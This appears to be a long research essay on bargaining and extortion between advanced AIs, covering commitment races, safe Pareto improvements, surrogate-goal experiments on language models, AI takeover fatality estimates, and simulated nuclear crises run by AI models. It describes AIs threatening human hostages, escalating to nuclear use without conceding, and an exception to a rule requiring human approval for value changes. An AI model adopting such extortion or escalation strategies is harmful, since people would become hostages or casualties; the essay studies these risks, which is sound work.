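The extra half point is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an AI could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. If it met an AI that demanded 51% instead, it would still keep 49%, the most it could have got from that rival, so it would lose nothing by gambling. If both use the full rule, the greedy AI gets 28% and its more moderate rival gets only 9%, so an AI that deters greed gives up a lot to do it.

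How well the rule works depends heavily on how far the demands overlap. If both sides demand d% (and d is at least 50), each ends up with 200 − 3d:

| Each side demands | Each side keeps | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

If both demand two thirds, nothing is left. The post expects superintelligences to guess each other's demands well, allowing for their own biases and each other's, so that any overlap stays small, but this is the point in dispute. The two successors that each demand 60% would destroy more than half of what they were dividing. In the hardware example, where two AIs sincerely disagree about which standard solution is fair, the same rule would leave A with 33 units and B with 17, and destroy the other 50. A milder rule would destroy less, but it would also discourage greedy demands less.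 If the punishment were harming hostages instead of destroying pie, even a small overlap would make some of them suffer.

In the comments, one reader asked why anyone would bargain over a pie they could just take. The author agreed that a superintelligence facing only humans would take what it wanted, and said commitment races arise between AIs that both have power. Another commenter expected fair outcomes because refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the decision to become a rock. If many agents became rocks and hid their origins, others would grow suspicious of every such ultimatum, and the trick would stop working.

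The author began to doubt the solution within days. In an update on 13 April, they wrote that each AI must think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other's threats begin to influence it. It is hard to plan for a rival without thinking about what the rival will do. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

On 16 April the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an AI that normally refuses ultimatums makes an exception for agents that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside for the AI. It avoids a fight with agents that are already committed, and it doesn't encourage new ones, because the exception excludes anyone it might have influenced. But if many AIs reason this way, agents that bind themselves early, without knowing that this will work, do better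 than the rest, and the race may start again. The author now thinks that proportional punishment might still work, but only to keep a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

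## Could AIs make failed threats harmless?

Even if capable AIs do sometimes make incompatible demands or misjudge who will pay, sceptics can argue that AIs able to foresee such failures could arrange in advance for them to do little damage. Alice and Bob may never agree on whether he should pay her, but both would prefer their dispute to end in something less wasteful than Alice pressing her button. AIs might then keep making threats, some of which would fail, without seriously harming anyone.

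Such arrangements are safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer first formalized in 2022. "Safe" means that no party ends up worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone.

### Improving a game without predicting it

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) introduces the idea with an example in which a friend must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. Normally the friend would have to guess how they would play each one. But if the games have the same strategic structure, and every outcome of one is better for both players than the matching outcome of the other, the friend can choose the better game without guessing.

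Ordinary agreements often lack this property. In Chicken, for example, a driver who expects the other to swerve would lose by agreeing to toss a coin to decide who swerves. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, or pretend to, they won't toss the coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem in a version of Chicken where driver B can also "concede", which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for B, but conceding gives the two drivers a higher total payoff than any other outcome.

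Instead of acting straight away, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already committed to a joint plan for each pair of answers, with payments between them. The table gives A's answer and payoff first:

| Answers | Payoffs in ordinary play | Payoffs under the plan | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
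| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which answer is better for a driver, given what that driver expects the other to write. The drivers should therefore write what they would otherwise have done, and neither can end up worse off.

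Some games allow no such improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. The 2022 method, in which the players have delegates play for them and change what the delegates care about, produced an improvement in about 6% of these games. Written answers backed by payments produced one in about 46%. Random games don't resemble extortion, so these figures are a poor guide to how often AIs could make a threat harmless.

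If an outsider is willing to bet on the result, improvements are possible in nearly every game that isn't purely competitive. In Chicken without the extra option, the drivers could commit to paying the outsider 24, instead of crashing, whenever they both write "dare". An outsider who thinks each driver has a one-in-six chance of writing "dare" would pay up to two thirds of a unit for this deal. The drivers share that money. If they both write "dare", they still lose as much as in a crash, but the outsider receives what they lose and no car is wrecked.

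### Settling a fight without fighting it

AIs could do something similar with a simulated fight. The two AIs that dispute hardware worth 100, where A would win a real fight with probability 0.6, could proceed like this:

1. Each AI chooses its demand as if a real fight would follow a disagreement.
2. Each commits to accept the result of a simulated fight, provided that the other has made the same commitment.
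3. If their demands clash, they run a simulation they both trust, or a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6.
4. The loser hands over the hardware.

A can now expect 60 from a clash instead of 50, and B can expect 40 instead of 30, because neither suffers the damage of a fight. They don't have to agree on a fair division first. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

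However, the AIs have to agree on the odds. If each has secrets about its strength, a simulation will be accurate only if both include their secrets in it. This would require a form of protected disclosure that nobody has yet built for such agents.

The substitute can also be violent. In one of the Center's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each then adds a clause saying that if their demands clash, both will try to take over without doomsday devices. The clause applies only if the other AI has one too. Both AIs prefer this, but humans, who aren't parties to the bargain, could still die in the struggle.

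### Giving Alice something harmless to threaten

A target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own, whereas a simulated fight requires both sides to take part. Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent manage his money, and Alice threatens to press her button unless the agent pays her $1,000. Bob gives his agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $500 of her own money, which is what pressing the button costs her. This goal has exactly as much weight as preventing her from pressing the button. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

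If the agent pays 60% of the time in response to either threat, the averages are:

| Alice's threat | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| To press the button | 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500 = $400 | 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 10,000 = $4,600 |
| To burn $500 | 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500 = $400 | 0.6 × 1,000 = $600 |

Alice does as well as before, and Bob loses much less. If she had threatened people instead of Bob's savings, those people would now be safe when the agent refused. But Bob pays as often as before, so a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortionists from gradually taking his resources.

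It also fails if Alice has another reason to press the button. Suppose she gets three cents' worth of pleasure from every dollar Bob loses. Pressing the button then costs her only $200 overall, so she would rather threaten to press it than threaten to burn $500. Bob would need a surrogate that costs her no more than $200. If she enjoyed his losses so much that she would press the button anyway, no surrogate would deflect her.

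### Why the agent has to care exactly as much

Suppose Bob's agent cares less about burnt money than about the button, and pays only half the time when Alice threatens to burn $500. That threat earns her $250 on average, while threatening to press the button still earns her $400, so she goes back to threatening to press the button and the surrogate goal achieves nothing.

An agent that cares too much about preventing money from being burnt invites extortion. If it pays 90% of the time, Alice gains $850 on average and Bob loses $900. The change is worse for a target that Alice would otherwise have left alone. She has no reason to threaten a target that pays 30% of the time, since she would lose $50 on average. But if that target's agent pays 40% of the time when she threatens to burn money, each threat earns her $100 on average and costs the target $400.

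If Bob's agent cares exactly as much about the surrogate threat as the original, Alice is indifferent between them and might still choose the harmful one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate. If Bob's agent treats burning $490 as equivalent to the button, Alice earns $404 from the harmless threat and $400 from the harmful one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions another option, making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice is too incompetent to notice the surrogate goal, the agent will refuse real threats more often than Bob would like.

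### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money. They believe this is the first experimental work on the subject. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless version that the model should ignore, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The test worked only after the models were given detailed instructions. Before that, some tended never to give in, and even strong models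 often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. The second was to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples) so that it responded to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. The third was scaffolding, meaning a program that splits a task into separate prompts. The program had the model check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then respond to the translation. The fourth used the same scaffolding, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

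The scaffolded version uses separate prompts, and the one that asks for a decision doesn't mention surrogate goals. This matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its prompt reveals that the threat is a surrogate one and that no real harm will follow.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the real threat before. They also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, to see whether the new goal affected decisions unrelated to extortion.

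| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Typical shift when money might burn for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasons in writing first, over 10 if it doesn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

The match is measured as an average squared difference, so a value of 0.001 would mean a gap of about three percentage points. The ranking was the same across models, though the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so often that the scaffolded method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

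Scaffolding had the fewest side effects overall. Both scaffolding and fine-tuning left responses to real threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Only the simple prompt lowered scores on a test of truthfulness, and only for a few models.

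These results are encouraging for the target's side of the problem, because fairly simple methods made models treat two different threats alike, as a surrogate goal requires. But the models could only give in or refuse. A real target might call in an ally or run advertisements to counter the rumours, and it is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be. The experiment also didn't include a threatener that chose between the two threats, so it doesn't show that a surrogate goal would deflect one.

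### Would each side have its own reason to join?

Two AIs may both do better by adopting a safe Pareto improvement, yet neither may want to be the one to offer it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, gives conditions under which each has its own reason to do so.

In the paper's example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one assistant's principal and 1 to the other's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they fail to agree, both principals get nothing. Each assistant might demand its favourite time because it expects the other to back down. But each can also add a clause to its program saying that if their demands clash and both programs have the clause, they meet at the third time. Against a program without the clause, the assistant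 acts as it would have anyway. It therefore loses nothing by adding the clause, provided that other programs don't treat it worse for doing so.

The two sides might still propose different fallbacks, which would recreate the dispute they were trying to escape. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make choosing a fallback harder, because the sides can then haggle over who gets the gains. In a solution by DiGiovanni and his co-authors, each program lists a set of fallbacks it would accept, and this set can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap.

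Under these assumptions, each side then gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least. In a bargaining dispute, that usually means each side does no worse than if it had surrendered completely.

This guarantee can be weak. If Bob could pay Alice any amount up to $10,000, the efficient outcome he likes least is paying all of it. Both that payment and the button would leave him with nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help him. If the button also put him $10,000 in debt, the guarantee would help by sparing him the debt. In the hardware dispute, the two AIs expect 50 and 30 from a fight, and either would get nothing by surrendering, so the guarantee doesn't prevent the fight.

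It does rule out failures that are worse for an AI than total surrender. Those could include the most extreme threats against humans being carried out, if the target AI would rather give up everything than let that happen. The paper also proves that agents with some beliefs have no incentive to accept anything better than this minimum.

The result assumes that the AIs can read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs and commit at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument still holds without simultaneous commitments, though it wants to check this more carefully. The authors expect they can extend the theory to cases where the AIs have private information, but have not done so.

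Each side must also be confident that the other won't punish it for offering a fallback. The argument is that an AI can withdraw its offer from anyone who bargains harder because of it, which would make bargaining harder self-defeating. But the researcher Lukas Finnveden noticed that the paper's program makes the offer unconditionally, so a counterpart loses little by bargaining harder. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it. It also worries that AIs might base their demands on crude signs, such as whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

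### When a softer landing encourages bigger demands

A driver who knows the cars are made of foam has less reason to swerve. This worry kept Clippy out of Friendly's scheme. The game in which two AIs each insist or yield shows how large the effect can be. Without any device, insisting is worthwhile only if the other AI is more than 50% likely to yield.

Suppose a simulated fight improves the result of a clash from −10 each to 15 each. Insisting then becomes worthwhile if the other AI is more than about 14% likely to yield. Two AIs that each put that chance at 40% would both have yielded without the simulation and received 50 each, but with it they both insist and receive 15 each. Every possible outcome is at least as good as before, but the AIs are worse off because they changed their behaviour.

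A safe improvement therefore protects the parties only if they keep bargaining as they would have without it. The Center describes two versions of this condition. Under "participation independence", an AI makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart accepts the device. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demand it would have made had it known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't accept. An AI that demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded 50% had it known the device wouldn't be used, meets only the first, weaker condition. Researchers haven't settled which condition a cautious counterpart would insist on.

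Surrogate goals create a similar temptation. Once Alice is threatening only to burn her own money, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, which would cut his average loss from $600 to nothing. But if Alice expects him to interfere, she will stick with the button, so Bob has to leave the decision to an agent that really has the surrogate goal and convince her that he has done so. People could try something similar by paying a negotiator according to the surrogate goal, which would give the negotiator a reason to ignore later pleas to stand firm.

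The Center suggests that an AI's counterparts could verify a surrogate goal by inspecting the change to the AI's goals. This might be easier than verifying what the AI would have demanded without the surrogate goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. In the Chicken example, each driver can see whether the other carried out the agreed plan. This is easier than checking the other driver's intentions in advance, but it deters cheating only if a driver who breaks the agreement can expect to suffer for it.

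### How early choices could rule these devices out

The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees with the sceptics that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. It doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, however, and its research agenda describes several ways AIs or their developers could lose the option before understanding its value.

An AI that commits too early to answering every refusal with real destruction can't later agree to a simulated fight. The order of commitments may also matter. If Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to bargain, it will choose a policy knowing that it would hate to see the money burned. If Bob sets the policy himself after the agent has adopted the goal, he knows that failure can't hurt him, so he has a strong reason to make the agent stubborn. Alice may then refuse to switch to the harmless threat.

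A sensible safety rule could also stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting from what they intended. If a war between AIs had already killed the humans, nobody could give that approval. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. Developers would have to think of this exception in advance and find a way to stop an AI from using it as a loophole.

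The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep such improvements possible where this takes little effort. It acknowledges that this work could backfire, for example by making AIs delay commitments that would have helped. It has also found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these devices, even with plenty of background material, though the evidence is anecdotal and the models' ability may change quickly.

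The sceptics' fallback therefore works only if both sides set up a device for making failed threats harmless before their threats become binding. Each must trust that the other hasn't raised its demands because of the device. An AI careful enough to arrange this is also less likely to rush into a demand incompatible with the other side's, so the device may be missing in the conflicts that most need it.

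## Would humans be worth threatening?

When a threat fails and no device softens the result, the harm falls on whatever the threatener took hostage. Some sceptics doubt that this would ever be people. Their argument is short:

- A threat works only if the target cares about what the threatener would harm.
- AIs whose goals have nothing to do with people don't care what happens to people.
- Such AIs will therefore threaten the things their rivals do care about, which leaves humans out.

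The first premise is right. Suppose Alice's button burned down the house of a stranger, Carol, instead of wiping out Bob's savings. Bob would lose nothing if Alice pressed it, so he wouldn't pay her, and she would gain nothing by spending $500. Likewise, an AI that only wants paperclips (the standard example of a goal that doesn't involve humans) might give up resources to protect its factories, but it wouldn't give up one paperclip to save a city, so a rival that understood this would threaten the factories.

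If no powerful AI cared about people, humans would not be worth threatening. But even one AI that cares about people and has something its rivals want gives those rivals a reason to threaten people.

Few versions of this argument, or replies to it, have been published. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes close to stating the argument. It asks why AIs that had seized power might actively want to kill people, and finds it "unclear why anyone would care" to do this to a powerless group. It does mention carrying out a threat as one possible reason. It estimates about an 8% chance that all such motives combined, including some unrelated to threats, would cause many deaths after a takeover. On the other side, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could share a good future, discusses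 threats in a few paragraphs. It says that very little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about the topic can make threats more likely.

### Having nothing to offer

People who doubt that AIs would bother with humans often mean instead that humans would have nothing to bargain with. Yudkowsky (2024) defends a version of this claim in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which argues against the hope that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of energy for everyone. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to every stranger who wants it, and an AI with no interest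 in humans has no more reason to give up the sunlight.

An AI would sell sunlight to humans only if they could use it to make something that the AI couldn't make or get with fewer resources without them. Horses ended up in glue factories after cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. The law of comparative advantage doesn't rule out a similar outcome for humans. It implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes one of them 26 hours of work and the other 50. If they specialise and trade, it takes 25 and 45. But the law compares trading with not trading, and the stronger country may do better still by taking the other's land.

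An AI that follows logical decision theory cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants, so it may not reward its creators as others hope it would. Suppose an AI promises its developers half of everything it will ever own if they switch it on. If they can't tell an AI that would keep this promise from one that would break it, they will switch on either, and the one that breaks it ends up with twice as much. Keeping the promise benefits the AI only if the developers can predict its decisions well enough to leave a promise-breaker switched off. Developers who could do that could probably build an AI that shared their values instead.

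These arguments make a good case that humans would be poor trading partners, but humans could still be useful hostages, because a hostage doesn't need anything to trade. A kidnapped child owns nothing that the kidnapper wants, but the parents pay the ransom. What a threatener can gain depends on how much the party being threatened owns and how much it cares about the hostage. Weakness even makes hostages more attractive, since someone who can't resist is easy to harm.

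The sunlight argument partly supports the sceptics, because an AI that wouldn't give up a few ten-billionths of its income to keep people alive wouldn't give that much to a threatener either. But Yudkowsky stresses that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. If one superintelligence does want people to live well, its wealth endangers them, because it could give a threatener an enormous ransom.

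### Who would have to care

The danger to humans depends on which of the powerful parties care about them:

| Situation | Possible target, and what a rival would threaten | How humans could come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI cares about humans | Any of the AIs, through its own goals | As a side effect of fighting or industry |
| One AI cares and its rival doesn't | The caring AI, through humans | Directly, as hostages |
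| Each AI serves a different group of people | Both AIs, through the people they serve | Directly, and as a side effect of fighting |
| An AI cares slightly | That AI, through humans, for modest demands | Directly, if the threatener asks for too much |
| An onlooker cares and could pay | The onlooker, through humans in somebody else's power | Directly, if the onlooker refuses |

In the first situation the sceptics are right about extortion, but AIs could still kill humans without threatening anyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* rejects the hope that an indifferent AI would let humans live because it has no particular reason to kill them, and argues that it would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth. Redwood Research describes how this could happen as a by-product of industry, for example if an AI's factories boiled the oceans or if it took the biosphere apart for materials. If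 misaligned AIs took over, Redwood expects that about half of the people now alive would die, and it puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, though it calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Someone whose main fear is prolonged suffering may still find this situation less frightening than the others, because neither AI gains by keeping people alive in misery.

Indifference to humans may also be rarer than the second premise suggests. An AI can have strange goals that still involve people. Redwood thinks AIs could develop preferences about humans because humans feature so heavily in their training. A reader commenting on the notes imagines an AI that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who tell it "amazing work" all day. A rival could threaten those simulated humans, who would be real victims if they were conscious.

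Forethought describes the second situation, with animals in place of people. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

### AIs that serve rival groups of people

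The second premise also fails if every AI serves somebody. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AIs with general human-level abilities will be designed to take orders. Two such AIs under rival governments would each have a population to protect, and each could threaten the other's population, as states already do through nuclear deterrence.

The essay itself warns about attacks. It predicts that whoever strikes first will win, probably by hiding and rapidly improving its AI, so vicious leaders may order an attack while better ones hope for peace. An attack that is worthwhile for its direct gains isn't an executed threat, but it would still kill people.

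*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how AIs behave in this role. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides chose from 30 options without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to all-out nuclear war. After one side took a nuclear step, anything from an alert to an attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. This fell to 18% when the step involved using nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. Depending on the model, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 64% to 86% of its games.

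This counts against the hope that an AI will look for a settlement once its people are in danger. But the populations were imaginary, newer models have replaced the three that Payne used, and the instructions described one side's leadership as tolerant of risk. And a side that doesn't de-escalate hasn't necessarily refused a specific demand. The results show that models given this role can be very reluctant to back down, but they are weaker evidence of what the models would do if real people were in danger.

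### AIs that care a little

Even if an AI cared about humans only slightly, that could be enough to save them in peacetime. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Redwood thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to do this, either because it cared a little itself or because somebody else would give it something in return. The reader with the simulated humans puts the chance at no more than 10–15%.

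In this reader's example of what slight caring might look like, the AI loses one unit of value if it kills one person and can get 1,000 units out of a star. Killing all 8 billion people would then be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. The example is meant to explain why such an AI might spare humans but give them nothing more, and it also shows how much a rival could extort. The AI should be willing to give up anything less than 8 million stars to save everybody, which might be a tiny part of what it eventually owns. If the rival demands 9 million, the AI should refuse, and everybody dies if the rival carries out its threat. The rival may not know where the limit lies, so it faces the same gamble as a threatener that has to guess how much its target would give up.

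If an AI cares only slightly about humans, that concern protects them less in a conflict. Redwood doubts that a very small motive would stop an AI from killing people if killing them helped it win. An AI could therefore care enough about humans to be worth extorting, but too little to put much effort into defending them.

Sometimes a third party cares about humans. An AI with no interest in humans might keep them alive because it expects to meet someone, such as an alien civilisation, who would offer something in return for their survival. This is trade if the AI would otherwise have cleared the Earth for its factories, and extortion if it would have left people alone and prepares to hurt them only because someone minds. The same AI could easily switch between the two, since it holds the people in both cases. Redwood adds that an AI might carry out a threat on behalf of another system in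 exchange for a reward, and expects the results of such threats to be worse than death.

### How alignment creates hostages

An AI is aligned with people if it reliably wants what they want. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) points out a drawback of alignment if the AI can be extorted. Suppose developers give an AI a complete and accurate account of human values, but they aren't certain that it can resist extortion. The most effective threat against it is then the worst possible outcome by those values, which for people would be far worse than death. The worst outcome for a paperclip maximiser is a universe without paperclips, which wouldn't require anyone to suffer. Many sceptics rely on Yudkowsky's arguments for refusing threats, but Yudkowsky didn't assume that the first powerful AIs would be able to refuse them.

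Yudkowsky's proposal is to keep complete human values out of early AIs. Developers would give an AI limited tasks, and it would avoid any side effects that its operators hadn't approved. They would also have it treat death and everything worse than death as equally bad. A threatener would then gain nothing by threatening such an AI with torture instead of killing. (Yudkowsky also considers deflecting threats to a harmless surrogate, but expects the simplest version to fail because the AI would leave that goal out of its successors.)

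However, the operators still know the difference between death and torture. If the AI takes orders from them, a threatener can make its demands to them, and they may tell the AI to give in. An AI like this would also have no reason to rescue people from torture if they were going to die anyway. The proposal suits a supervised AI with a narrow job, but it would be harder to apply to a superintelligence that had to protect people from other superintelligences on its own.

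Aligning one AI while its rivals remain unaligned could give those rivals a reason to threaten humans. This doesn't make alignment a mistake. If no powerful AI cared about humans, they would have no protector and could easily lose everything. Whether they would be better off with a protector that rivals can extort depends on how likely the rivals are to carry out their threats, and on how much worse than extinction the results would be.

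An aligned AI can respond to this by refusing, which puts the hostages at risk. It can also deter threats by promising to retaliate, since a rival with factories all over the solar system has plenty to lose. Or it can make the hostages harder to hurt. In the story of the button, Bob should pay $1,000 if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press it. Suppose he installs a safeguard that blocks the button four times out of five. If she presses it, he now loses $2,000 on average, so he should pay only if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that she will. An AI could protect people in the same way by spreading them out or guarding them better, though this is difficult while nearly all of them live on the surface of one planet.

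### What a threatener would choose to harm

Even a threatener that faces an aligned AI may leave living humans alone, because it will look for the harm that takes the fewest resources to inflict and is still enough to make its target give in. Suppose Alice has a second button, which costs her $100 to press and burns down Bob's workshop, worth $6,000 to him. Losing his savings would be worse, but if he is convinced that she will follow through, he will pay $1,000 to avoid either loss. Alice prefers to threaten the workshop, since a refusal then costs her $100 instead of $500. That threat is worth making if he is more than 9% likely to pay, compared with 33% for the original button.

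The easiest hostages for a superintelligence to obtain might be simulated people created for the purpose. If the target cares about all human-like minds, a threatener could run these simulations on its own computers and threaten to mistreat the people in them. The target couldn't protect them without attacking those computers. Living humans would be safer as a result, but anyone who thinks simulated people can suffer would still have reason to worry.

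The choice also depends on what kind of concern the target has. Suppose an aligned AI counts future lives as much as present ones, and believes that a single star could support 10 billion good lives. It won't give up even one star to save the 8 billion people alive today, whereas the AI that cared slightly would have given up nearly 8 million stars. A scope-sensitive AI (one that cares in proportion to the number of lives) is hard to extort with the present population, so a threatener would need many more hostages or a much smaller demand. This protects the AI's resources better than it protects the hostages, because if a threatener misjudges the AI and threatens the Earth anyway, the AI will refuse and the threatener may carry out the threat.

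Humans might be safest if nearly every powerful AI cared about them, since anyone who harmed them would then risk retaliation from many AIs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice has a button that takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten act together, she can get at most $1,000 out of any one of them and has to fear retaliation from all ten. If they don't, she can extort them one at a time without much risk. She could also make her demand to all ten at once, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

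Baumann sees this as a weak argument for spreading one's values, since spreading them also has the opposite effect. The more agents share a value, the more often a threatener will find a victim who holds it. For humans, the number of AIs that care about them may matter less than whether those AIs would act together against one that didn't.

### Are scruples a disadvantage?

An AI that shares human values may also share human scruples and refuse to threaten anyone. Forethought worries that people with the correct moral view might be less willing to make threats than their rivals, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A scrupulous AI that lost 10% of its remaining resources in each round of extortion, and never recovered any, would have lost more than half after seven rounds.

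Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* discusses a general version of this worry. Under what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, good agents have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for others. An AI that wants happy lives can compete just as a paperclip maximiser would, and differ only in what it finally builds. Carlsmith lists several ways this assumption could be false, three of which apply to extortion: good agents may follow moral rules that others ignore, the winning strategy may itself cause suffering, and good agents may have to protect "frail biological humans" while their rivals have nothing so fragile to protect.

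In Payne's simulations, restraint put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage. It played cautiously in games without a deadline and lost all four of those against other models, even though it had the stronger nuclear arsenal. Its opponents escalated because they predicted, from its signals of restraint, that it would not respond. In games with a deadline it became much more aggressive and won six out of eight. Restraint seems to have done badly mainly against opponents that lacked it. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the crisis lasted the full 40 turns, while a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 ended in seven, with one side knocked out. The number of games is small, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

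Scruples may handicap an aligned AI less than this suggests. A rule against making the first threat doesn't forbid retaliation, which most human moralities allow. A rival that only wants paperclips can threaten billions of people, but the aligned AI can retaliate against its paperclips without hurting anybody. This advantage disappears when both AIs serve people, because retaliation then means harming the other side's population.

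An aligned AI might also start out more powerful than its rivals and keep its lead. If people have built a safe AI, they may well have good tools for inspecting AIs in general, which would help them catch an extortionist before it was ready. Finally, an aligned AI might make threats itself, since many people would approve of threats made on their behalf. It would then lose fewer resources, but there would be more threats in total, and so more chances for one to fail.

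If scruples turn out to be a serious disadvantage, an agreement among AIs may not fix it. Carlsmith distinguishes between races that leave everyone worse off, which all sides would like to stop, and contests in which one side has an advantage. Extortion can be either, since most agents would gain if it became harder, but an AI confident of always being the threatener has no reason to help. Forethought also doubts that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

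The alternative is to stop such AIs from becoming powerful, for instance by forbidding people to build them or by limiting how many weapons anyone may have. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need some such limits on competition, but finds the prospect frightening. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and power, and could become a tyrant or halt growth and discovery.

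## Will the first AIs to bargain be good at it?

The sceptics describe superintelligences that can verify each other's promises, predict each other's policies and avoid careless commitments. An AI could do a lot of damage without any of these abilities. The first AIs able to threaten something terrible may be much worse at bargaining than their successors, and humans would face the consequences of their mistakes.

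### Power may arrive before skill

A government could put an AI in charge of weapons or a power grid as soon as the AI ran them better than human operators, even if the AI couldn't prove to a rival what it would do. Such proof may require something like a protected way to disclose secrets, which nobody has yet built for such agents.

Half-developed tools for making threats credible could be worse than none, because a threatener that can convince many of its targets, but not all, has reason to make threats and will have to carry some of them out. Early AIs could spend some time at that stage.

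The first AIs to bargain may also lose too much by waiting for better tools. In the game where two AIs want the same resource, suppose a lottery that both can trust will soon be available. An AI that waits for it gets 50 on average if its rival also waits, but only 20 if the rival has already insisted on the larger share. Yielding has the same payoffs, so a rival can exploit an AI that waits just as it can exploit one that yields. If 80% of AIs wait, insisting now is worth 62 on average and waiting is worth 44. The more likely an AI thinks its rivals are to wait, the more it gains by insisting now. A penalty of more than 30 for committing early would remove that gain, but somebody would have to detect early commitments and be strong enough to punish them.

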